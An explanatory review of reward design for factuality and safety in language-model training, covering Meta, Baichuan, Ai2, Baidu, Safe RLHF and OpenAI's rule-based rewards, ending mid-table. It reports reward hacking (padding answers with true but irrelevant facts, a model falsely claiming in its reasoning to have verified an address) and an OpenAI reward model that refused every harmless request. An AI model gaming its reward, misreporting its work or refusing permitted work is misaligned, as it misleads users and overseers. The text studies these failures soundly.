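Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has produced strong reasoning models, but some of them make more false claims than the models they were trained from. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) used VeriScore to measure this on six sets of fact-seeking questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had an average precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

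Meta's team then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with claim checking inside the training loop. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. By running the extractions, searches and checks in parallel, on 32 processors set aside for the purpose, the team cut this to under five seconds. The reward for a properly formatted answer was

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

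where F is the number of supported claims and T the number of all claims. The middle term rewards detail. The last is a check on relevance and general quality, in which the untrained Llama model writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. A badly formatted answer gets −1.

With λ at 0.01 and no preference bonus, an answer that makes one supported claim earns 1/2 + 0.01 × log 2, or 0.507. A 40-claim answer with 36 supported claims earns 36/41 + 0.01 × log 37, or 0.914. If only 20 of the 40 claims are supported, the answer earns 0.518, still slightly more than the answer with one supported claim.

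Most of that difference comes from the extra 1 in the denominator, which Meta added to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with no errors scores 0.5 with one claim, 0.67 with two and 0.91 with ten. The precision term therefore rewards some detail even when λ is zero.

In a 40-claim answer, a preference bonus of 0.1 raises the score about as much as four more supported claims. With λ at zero, the judge's preferred answer scores 0.880 with 32 supported claims, and the other answer scores 0.878 with 36.

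### True padding and the Leon Wildes answer

Meta trained the model with different parts of the reward switched on. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
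| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together works best if answers are judged only by their claims, since the answers contain more true statements and a smaller share of false ones. But these answers did worst when GPT-4o judged them. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

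In an extreme case from an early training run, the model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scores high on precision and detail even though it omits what Wildes is best known for, defending John Lennon against deportation.

Some algebra shows why padding works. Suppose an answer has F supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more claim that has a probability p of passing the check. The expected precision term changes from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2), which is an increase whenever

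p > F/(T + 1)

For the answer with 36 supported claims out of 40, the threshold is 0.878, so adding a textbook fact about immigration law with a 99% chance of passing raises the reward. Adding a fact about Wildes to which the model gives an 80% probability lowers it, even though the user asked about Wildes.

Meta chose the reward that scored precision and relevance but not detail for its main model. That model's precision was 23.1 percentage points higher than the original model's, and it made 23% more supported claims. Its 54.4% win rate against the original model was due in large part to one set of questions, LongFact, where the rate was 65.2%. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts, the rate was 47.1%, so the judge slightly preferred the original model.

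For comparison, the team also used VeriScore to choose pairs of answers for DPO. The resulting model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, even though the team matched the two answers in each pair for length.

In a published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model wrote that the philosopher W. V. Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model left this out, along with a doubtful claim about the hospital's founder and a made-up number of emergency visits. In its reasoning before the answer, it wrote that the hospital's address "should be correct, as I've verified it before", although it had no search tool. The reward covered only the final answer, so nothing in training discouraged such false statements in the reasoning.

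No human checked the results, mainly because of the cost. Meta used different models to check claims in training and in evaluation, and a stronger judge for the win rate, which makes it less likely that the policy just learned the quirks of one grader. But this doesn't protect against weaknesses in the VeriScore method, which both sets of checks use.

### A simple penalty in medical training

Developers at the Chinese company Baichuan had the same problem with medical answers. Their previous model was trained on rubric scores, and once it met the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain the last few points, which increased the risk of false claims. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a policy can exploit the obvious remedy, which is to subtract the share of false claims from the rubric score. The policy can dilute its errors with true but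 trivial claims. If 4 of an answer's 20 claims are false, the penalty is 0.2, and adding 20 trivial claims halves it. The policy can also write shorter, more cautious answers that leave out useful content.

Baichuan's fix groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once, so that paraphrases no longer dilute the errors. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, to penalize errors in a diagnosis more than errors in marginal remarks. Under the published formula, though, a trivial claim could still get a high weight because it closely matches the trivial sentence it came from. The grouping should stop repetition, but the rubric may be needed to catch varied padding of the Leon Wildes kind.

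The second part switches the penalty on gradually:

reward = rubric score + w × factuality penalty

The weight w is close to 0 when the rubric score is below 0.75, 0.5 at a score of 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. This lets the model learn to give good medical answers before errors reduce its reward much. As a side effect, an answer with a higher rubric score can earn a lower reward. If 30% of an answer's weighted claims fail the check, the reward is about 0.75 at a rubric score of 0.75 but only 0.65 at a rubric score of 0.95.

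In the final model's answers, 2.45% of claims were refuted and 2.07% were uncertain, compared with 4.68% and 3.64% for a version trained without this method. The final model scored slightly lower on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with 65.1 compared with 66.2. The same kind of pipeline produced both the training rewards and these error rates, although the evaluation used a stronger extractor and fresh searches.

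The Baichuan team also compared the model's false claims with what it appeared to believe when probed separately. The two matched in 44.9% of cases, a larger share than before training. *Baichuan-M3* interprets the errors that remained after training as mostly "honest", meaning that the model states what it wrongly believes. But in the other 55.1% of cases, the false claims conflicted at least partly with the model's apparent beliefs.

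### All or nothing

Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a separate team from Meta's, dropped partial credit. Their judge compares the whole answer with eight passages from web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. Skipping claim extraction made the reward two to four times as fast to compute as a VeriScore reward.

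Under this rule, adding any claim that might be wrong lowers the expected reward, however relevant the claim is. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the judge catches every error, a one-claim answer has a 90% chance of receiving the reward, a ten-claim answer 35% and a 40-claim answer 1.5%. Long answers could also leave the policy with little to learn from. With 40-claim answers, about 89% of groups of eight would contain no successful answer, and GRPO would get no signal from the reward in those groups.

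The safest answer under this rule is "I don't know", which contradicts nothing and earns the maximum score of 1. Under Meta's formula, the same reply has no supported claims and earns 0, or 0.1 if the judge prefers it. The Washington team relied on the drift penalty to stop the policy from giving such uninformative answers. In one comparison, a penalty strength (β) of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 kept them informative. The main experiments used 0.001 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for a 4-billion-parameter one, so a safe setting for one model may not suit another.

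The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B. The long answers were biographies and descriptions of other people, places and things. The short answers were to questions from PopQA, which covers more and less famous subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers, and the results are adjusted for length.

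| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Overall quality, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward led by only about three percentage points on long answers. It did far better on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by 1.4% in relative terms, compared with 22.8% when the reward was the share of supported claims. Rewarding overall quality made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1 out of 10.

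In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model mostly stopped making claims it was likely to get wrong.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

The instructions for short questions allowed the model to say it did not know, and after binary training it did so on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The published rates imply that, per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 71 to 27 on PopQA and from 50 to 28 on GPQA. Correct answers fell less, from about 20 to 18 on PopQA and from about 49 to 44 on GPQA.

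The model therefore gave up a few correct answers to avoid many wrong ones. Training did not erase its knowledge, since its accuracy when the prompt required a best guess was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, both slightly higher than before training. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user, since a pharmacist would probably prefer a model that abstains when unsure, while a quiz contestant would rather guess.

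Abstention works badly when a question calls for a long answer, because a refusal withholds everything the model does know. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used five sets of such questions to test models, including some trained to abstain. The score combined precision with a measure of coverage and was 0 for any answer without a supported claim. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after it was trained to abstain. Because this scoring rule guarantees a poor result for refusals and the binary reward guarantees a good one, neither experiment shows how often a model should refuse.

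### A fairer comparison of the two rewards

The 22.8% fall on AlpacaEval is weak evidence against Meta's reward. Chen and colleagues at Washington describe the reward in their continuous baseline as the percentage of correct claims and mention no term for relevance. This resembles the precision-only version of Meta's reward, which Meta had already found to reduce answer quality. Training of the baseline also stopped after 1,000 steps instead of about 2,000 because other abilities were deteriorating.

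Luo and colleagues trained models with both rewards again, adding detail and relevance terms to the continuous one. On Qwen3-8B, average precision was 60.2% before training, 60.3% after training with the continuous reward and 62.7% after training with the binary one. Across five models, neither reward changed average precision by more than 2.5 percentage points. On the two Llama models, the main effect was on coverage, which rose by more than ten points under both rewards while precision stayed level or fell slightly.

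These results are hard to reconcile with Meta's gain of 23.1 points, which also came from a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Luo's team was testing a rival method, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. The starting scores also differed. Before factuality training, the Llama model's precision on Factory-Hard was 22.2% in Meta's tests and 58.9% in Luo's. Luo's team had first taught its copy to reason, but it also used GPT-5 to grade, and a gap that large suggests the choice of grader matters a great deal. The size of the benefit will be uncertain until somebody runs both rewards with the same grader and checks a sample by hand.

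### Saying less and erring less

Luo and colleagues also give a simple rule for deciding what to include. Suppose a true statement is worth u to the reader, a false one costs c, and leaving it out is worth nothing. A model should then include a statement if its probability of being true is at least

c / (u + c)

If an error does three times as much harm as a true statement does good, the threshold is 0.75. Unlike the threshold under the precision reward, it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the rest of the answer.

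One method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to leave the unreliable material out of its answer. To make the training examples, the researchers scored each step by the share of its claims that were supported, then had GPT-5 rewrite the original answers using only the reliable steps. On Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, while coverage fell from 79.4% to 73.1%.

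A cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 for calling a step reliable scored best because the benchmark gives equal weight to precision and coverage. By the rule above, a cut-off of 0.4 suits a reader for whom a false statement does only two-thirds as much harm as a true one does good. That ratio may be acceptable for trivia, but few people would choose it for medical advice.

Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) made coverage part of the reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they sampled eight answers per question from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist. The policy received credit for including those facts and for stating them correctly. A separate reward model, trained on the checked claims, scored how likely each claim in an answer was to be true.

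Changing the weights on the truthfulness score and the checklist showed a trade-off between precision and coverage. On LongWiki, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, the starting model had a precision of 43.5% and a coverage of 66.1%. Training on the truthfulness score alone raised precision to 72.4% and cut coverage to 36.9%. With half the weight on each, precision was 55.2% and coverage was 68.1%. On another set, LongFact, a judge compared each trained model with the starting model, and preferred the truthfulness-only model 36.8% of the time and the equally weighted model 94.6% of the time.

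This reward needs no web searches during training and took about 2 seconds per answer when run in parallel, compared with nearly 11 for FActScore or VeriScore. However, it encourages the policy to repeat what the starting model could already generate, and the reward model, like Nvidia's, estimates truth without retrieving evidence.

### What the graders miss

Many true statements, such as details of local history or results in unscanned journals, have no web page to support them. VeriScore counts these claims as unsupported, so training with it discourages them even though they are true. The binary judge passes anything that its documents do not contradict, so it may not penalize an invented detail about an obscure person.

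The way the Washington team collected its documents makes this more likely. To save time, the team gathered up to ten web pages per prompt in advance by searching for the text of an existing chatbot answer. If the policy writes about something that answer did not mention, the pages may well not cover it. The policy does not seem to have relied heavily on this gap, because false claims also fell in the evaluation, where every claim needed positive support.

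Verifiers also have trouble labelling claims that lack sufficient evidence. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search for evidence and judge claims. They found that larger models tended to avoid the label "not enough info" and give a definite verdict instead. Their reward gives full credit for a correct "support" or "refute" only if the model has also found all the evidence that human annotators marked, which reduces the reward for lucky guesses.

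If the evidence is wrong, the grade will be wrong too. Search results can offer plenty of support for an answer that repeats a popular myth and may seem to contradict one that corrects it. For checking single claims, the Washington researchers prompted the verifier to consider whether a source is trustworthy, but they did not report testing how well it does so. Baidu's checklists depend on a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025, so they can't confirm anything that happened later.

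Shortcuts that make the checks practical also introduce errors. Baichuan stores past verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings, which cut its searches by about 85%. *Baichuan-M3* reports that this method can treat two claims as equivalent when they give slightly different drug doses.

Claim checking is weakest where an answer misleads by leaving something out. The binary judge's instructions state that an omission is not a factual error. The instructions for extracting claims, which the Washington team used for its continuous reward and its evaluation, exclude advice and instructions. If an answer recommended scrubbing bathroom tiles with bleach and vinegar because acid makes bleach a stronger disinfectant, only the statement about acid would be extracted. That statement is true, so the answer would have a factual precision of 100%. The binary judge would probably pass it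 too, because a web page warning that the mixture releases chlorine gas would not contradict anything in the answer.

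## Safety labelled separately by people in Safe RLHF

Advice to mix bleach and vinegar can pass a check of its factual claims and still injure someone, so safety needs its own score. Researchers at Peking University asked people to judge safety separately from helpfulness, then trained a cost model on those judgments. A cost model is a reward model for harm that gives higher scores to more harmful answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the training method, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the labelling method and a large public dataset made with it.

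### Two questions in one preference

Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. A rater who has to choose the better answer must weigh harm against help, and two raters may do this differently. When they do, the reward model learns from contradictory labels. If raters instead judge helpfulness and safety separately, they can label the full answer as more helpful and the refusal as safer without weighing one against the other.

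The BeaverTails instructions deliberately exclude law and morality from the helpfulness ranking. Raters must rank a crime plan higher the more detailed and workable it is. This leaves all judgement of harm to the safety labels.

### Categories, a label and two rankings

About 70 raters first checked each prompt and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, theft, privacy violations and self-harm. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They judged the two together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counted as safe, while "I agree!" in reply to a bigoted remark counted as unsafe.

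One category covers misinformation about ethics, law and safety, and would probably include the bleach advice. Other factual errors don't count as unsafe. For example, the guidelines classify a badly wrong account of what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe, because the error has no bearing on anyone's safety, the law or morality.

Raters then saw several answers to one prompt, with their safety labels, and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to come above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that offered guidance or explained the law ranked above a bare refusal.

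The team had originally asked raters to do all this in one pass. Raters and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could be harmless, and about how a model should handle marijuana legalisation or gun control. During the first two weeks the researchers rejected every batch. Splitting the task raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%, and over two months the raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

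### How often raters agreed with one another

The table gives the published agreement rates between raters. The kappas are estimates that assume chance agreement of 50% for the rankings and 51% for the safety label. The 51% is based on raters having labelled 55% of BeaverTails answers unsafe.

| Judgement | Dataset | Agreement | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | BeaverTails | 81.7% | 0.63 |
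| Helpfulness ranking | BeaverTails | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Harmlessness ranking | BeaverTails | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness ranking | Safe RLHF | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Harmlessness ranking | Safe RLHF | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Single overall preference | Safe RLHF | 61.7% | 0.23 |

Raters agreed much more often on whether an answer was safe than on which of two answers was safer. In Safe RLHF, asking about helpfulness and safety separately raised agreement on rankings by five to seven percentage points. In BeaverTails, though, raters agreed on the separate rankings only about as often as Safe RLHF's raters agreed on a single overall preference. The two studies used different answers, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that separate questions don't always make ranking easy.

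Dai and colleagues also report that researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, compared with less than 80% of the single preferences. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample, which makes the higher approval rate less impressive.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness ranking and the safety label. For each pair of answers, its loss is

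loss = −log σ(cost of more harmful answer − cost of less harmful answer) − log σ(s₁ × cost of more harmful answer) − log σ(s₂ × cost of less harmful answer)

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each s is +1 if raters labelled that answer unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term trains the model to put the answers in the right order. The other two push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

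Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer a cost of 2 and a safe answer a cost of −1. The three terms of the loss are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the ranking term unchanged, but the safe answer now has a cost of 2, and the loss rises to 2.18.

Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and a developer can set a limit on harm relative to it. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) later compared costs with safety grades from human raters. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the rating scale also divided unsafe answers from safe ones.

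Ranking answers by harm also matters. In one test, BeaverTails replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used the highest probability as the cost. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy less harmful than the starting model in 64.5% of comparisons, compared with 82.6% for the policy trained with the cost model. The classifiers can identify two answers as unsafe, but they aren't trained to rank them by harm.

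### A limit on average harm

Nvidia's weighted sum lets a gain in one quality pay for a loss in another. Safe RLHF instead sets a constraint:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. The average can satisfy a limit of zero even when some answers exceed it. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 have an average of −0.8.

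To enforce the limit, training subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

score = reward − λ × cost

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. λ rises while average cost exceeds the limit, which gives harm more weight in training. It falls when average cost is below the limit, so training can concentrate on helpfulness.

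The next table uses invented numbers to trace two updates. The limit is 0, α is 0.1 and λ starts at 1. The policy can give a helpful but unsafe answer with a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, or a safe but less helpful one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1.5.

| Stage | Average cost measured | λ | Score of unsafe answer | Score of safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
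| After first update | 2 | 1.22 | 3.56 | 3.83 |
| After second update | −1 | 1.08 | 3.84 | 3.62 |

After the first update, the safe answer scores higher than the unsafe one. The policy's average cost then falls to −1, so the second update reduces the weight on cost, and the unsafe answer scores higher again. Because the limit applies to the average cost, it allows some unsafe answers as long as enough others are safe. Setting the limit below zero leaves a margin, and Dai and colleagues lowered it from 0 in their first round of training to −3 in the second and third.

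Safe RLHF also compared its method with a fixed weighted sum, using seven weights on cost from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still preferred the Safe RLHF policy. If the multiplier λ settled at a steady value, a developer who guessed that value could in principle reach a similar balance with a fixed weight. With the multiplier, nobody has to guess, and the weight can change as the policy does.

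Later researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet its limit, and proposes a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Such methods still rely on a learned cost model. If that model gives a dangerous answer a negative cost, the constraint will not prevent the answer.

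### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that readily gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Each round began with fresh answers from the current model, new human labels, and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that worked. For example, the first-round model refused to name the ideal murder weapon but still discussed the merits of knives and guns.

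The first two rounds mainly reduced harm. By the third, the model was safe enough for training to shift towards helpfulness. Raters flagged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, but only 2.5% of the final model's. In human comparisons scored with Elo, the rating system used in chess, the final model gained 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would therefore prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

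These are large improvements over a weak starting point. The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories as the training labels, and some came from the same red-teaming sessions, so the 2.5% may not hold for new kinds of attack. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the model refused harmless requests. Ji and colleagues found that a model trained on BeaverTails was less safe when they sampled its answers with more randomness. In one of these answers, it advised an aspiring mafia boss to use intimidation and threats to prevent bad press.

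The cost model, which was used to enforce the limit, also became less accurate. It classified 95.6% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third, perhaps because the remaining unsafe answers were harder to spot.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from separate labels. PKU-SafeRLHF contains separate rankings and single preferences for the same pairs of answers. Ji and colleagues used it to train three Llama-based models and compared each with its starting version. The separate rankings raised the win rate for helpfulness by 3 to 6 percentage points more than the single preferences did, and the win rate for harmlessness by 0.4 to 5.7 points more. But training on the separate rankings also used the constraint, while training on the single preferences used ordinary RLHF, so either the labels or the constraint could have produced the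 difference.

### The case for averaging disagreement away

If a developer has a written policy, there should be a correct judgement about whether an answer breaks it, and a rater who judges differently has made a mistake. On this view, the remedy is better instructions, better raters and more of them. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) follows this approach. Three trained experts label each answer independently against a detailed definition of the harm, and review their disagreements only after recording their labels. The result is a single "gold" label.

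A lot of disagreement between raters is error. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

The rating form can add noise too. DICES raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made their overall rating unsafe. If a rater accidentally ticked "yes" on 2% of questions, those errors alone would make the rater's overall rating unsafe for 28% of safe conversations. A majority vote among raters would remove nearly all such errors.

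PKU-SafeRLHF had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels before raters decided, and Ji and colleagues report that this made the labels much more consistent. However, raters may defer to a shared suggestion, so agreement can rise even when the suggestion is wrong.

### The case for keeping it

Using many raters cancels out random errors but not differences of opinion. Suppose 40% of people sincerely consider an answer unsafe. A majority vote of three randomly chosen raters will label it unsafe about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is asked. With 101 raters, the chance falls to about 2%, which makes the label reliable but leaves out the view of the 40% who consider the answer unsafe.

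*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing body of research that treats such disagreement as evidence about people's values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns mental health, argues that treating a combined label as the truth is especially dangerous where safety is at stake. It cites the finding that raters' demographic backgrounds predicted some of the disagreement in DICES, which would be unlikely if raters had disagreed purely out of carelessness.

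Newer datasets show similar differences. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated pairs of prompts and AI-generated images. Women consistently flagged more harm than men, including most of what men flagged. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 pairs as biased that raters outside their group had marked safe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws on an earlier set of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity. In that set, religious leaning, age and sexuality had the clearest effects on ratings.

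Group averages still reveal little about an individual rater. Aroyo and colleagues caution that some demographic traits matter more than others, and that they can't yet reliably separate sincere disagreement from error. After removing raters who did poor work, they had only 13 multiracial raters left, too few to represent such a varied group.

A developer who keeps the disagreement among raters could train on the share who consider an answer unsafe, or treat an answer as unsafe if most members of any one group object. The second rule protects minorities better but would make the model refuse more often. Safe RLHF needs a zero point between safe and unsafe answers, so somebody has to choose where to put it.

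### What the policy leaves open

Some disagreement between raters comes from ambiguous instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes this cause from raters' mistakes and differences in values. It trains a simple model of each rater's labels to infer the rules that rater is following. If raters read a rule differently, the developer can rewrite it. But the paper notes that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule can require a moral choice.

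In BeaverTails, early disputes about marijuana and gun control were partly about values. The final guidelines settled them by requiring neutral answers on controversial subjects and labelling strong opinions unsafe. Agreement rose, but it would have risen just as much under the opposite rule, if raters had followed it. The researchers had also hired only raters who agreed with them on at least 90% of a screening test, and they acknowledge that the raters had similar cultural backgrounds.

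Many people would dispute some of PKU-SafeRLHF's definitions. Under these definitions, moderate harm includes organised but unauthorised medium-sized protests and expressing a wish to overthrow the government, even without acting on it.

Experts and the public can also disagree about what is unsafe. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, only the experts judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so ordinary ones would probably produce less disagreement. But a cost model trained on the experts' labels would give positive costs to many replies that a model trained on the majority's labels would score below zero. Safe RLHF would enforce either model's boundary equally well.

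## Safety graded by a model in OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A human safety label reflects the developer's rules at the time of labeling. If the developer later changes the rules, some labels become wrong, and somebody has to find and replace them. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe this as an expensive problem for OpenAI, whose rules change as its models improve and people find new uses for them.

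Even when the rules stayed the same, vague instructions led raters to rely on their own ideas of how a refusal should sound, which could make the trained model overcautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some raters who ranked replies to requests about self-harm favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

OpenAI turns its safety rules into yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers during training. The company has used these rule-based rewards since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*.

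### Written principles in Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already replaced human harm labels with a short list of written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model answers harmful requests, then criticises and rewrites its answers using a principle, and Anthropic trains it on the rewritten answers. A language model then chooses which of two new answers better fits a principle, and these choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted the model to explain its objections instead of giving evasive replies, and to be able to change the principles without collecting new human labels.

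Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the judge. OpenAI had detailed rules about which requests to refuse and in what tone. It also wanted to avoid having a reward model learn the rules from examples, because that had gone badly wrong with its human labels.

### A reward model that could not recognise a needless refusal

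To compare human labels with rule-based rewards, OpenAI had experienced raters score four answers to each safety-related prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. The first model trained on their labels never gave an unsafe answer in the evaluation, but it also refused every harmless request.

The reward model learned to score a refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer, even when the request was harmless, although the raters had not asked for this. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that raters had scored badly, so the safety data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. That was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

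This was over-refusal caused by a scoring error. OpenAI corrected it by adding a low-ranked refusal to the examples for every harmless prompt, and used the corrected data in the comparison below. A rule-based reward doesn't depend on this balance of examples. If the model refuses a harmless request during training, the judge can identify the refusal and the reward falls immediately.

### From a safety policy to a reward

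The example policy in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It sorts requests into three types. The model should fully answer harmless requests, briefly refuse requests such as those for criminal advice, and respond sympathetically to people at risk of self-harm while declining to describe methods.

OpenAI then wrote 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. A proposition might state that the answer apologises, says it cannot help, criticises the user or contains disallowed content. For each type of request, rules rank answers by which propositions are true of them. When the model should refuse briefly, the best answer contains a short apology and a statement that it can't help, and nothing more. A refusal that scolds the user ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks last.

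The judge reads the request, the answer and one proposition, and has to reply "yes" or "no". OpenAI uses the probability that the judge assigns to "yes" instead of the reply itself. A small linear model multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

The linear model also takes as input the probability that the answer belongs to each of five broad classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". OpenAI calculates each class's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions.

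To choose the weights, OpenAI had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. For every pair of differently ranked answers, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts of each type would have been enough. Humans contributed much less than in ordinary RLHF. Researchers labelled 518 answers and used them to refine the judge's instructions.

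### One request, with invented numbers

Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick a colleague into revealing her password. The table shows scores for three possible answers, based on only four propositions. The weights, probabilities and helpfulness scores are illustrative.

| Proposition or score | Weight | Polite refusal | Scolding refusal | The requested email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises | +1.0 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
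| Says it cannot help | +1.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Judges the user | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Gives disallowed content | −4.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Rule-based reward | – | 2.35 | 0.15 | −3.78 |
| Helpfulness reward | – | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Total reward | – | 2.85 | 0.95 | −1.78 |

The helpfulness model alone would have put the email first and the polite refusal last. The rule-based reward reverses that order.

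If the weight on judging the user were zero, the polite refusal would score 2.88 and the scolding one 2.30. The order would still be right, but the gap would be only 0.58, so the loss would be 0.42 and fitting would push the weight below zero.

Harmless requests have their own set of weights, which penalise refusals. The helpfulness reward still matters for these requests, because the rules can detect a refusal but are worse at distinguishing an excellent answer from a mediocre one.

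### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

Mu and colleagues compared a large model trained only for helpfulness with one that also learned from the corrected human safety labels and one that used rule-based rewards. Researchers who knew the policy well graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column shows how often OpenAI's automatic judge found disallowed content in answers to 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

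| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Needless refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
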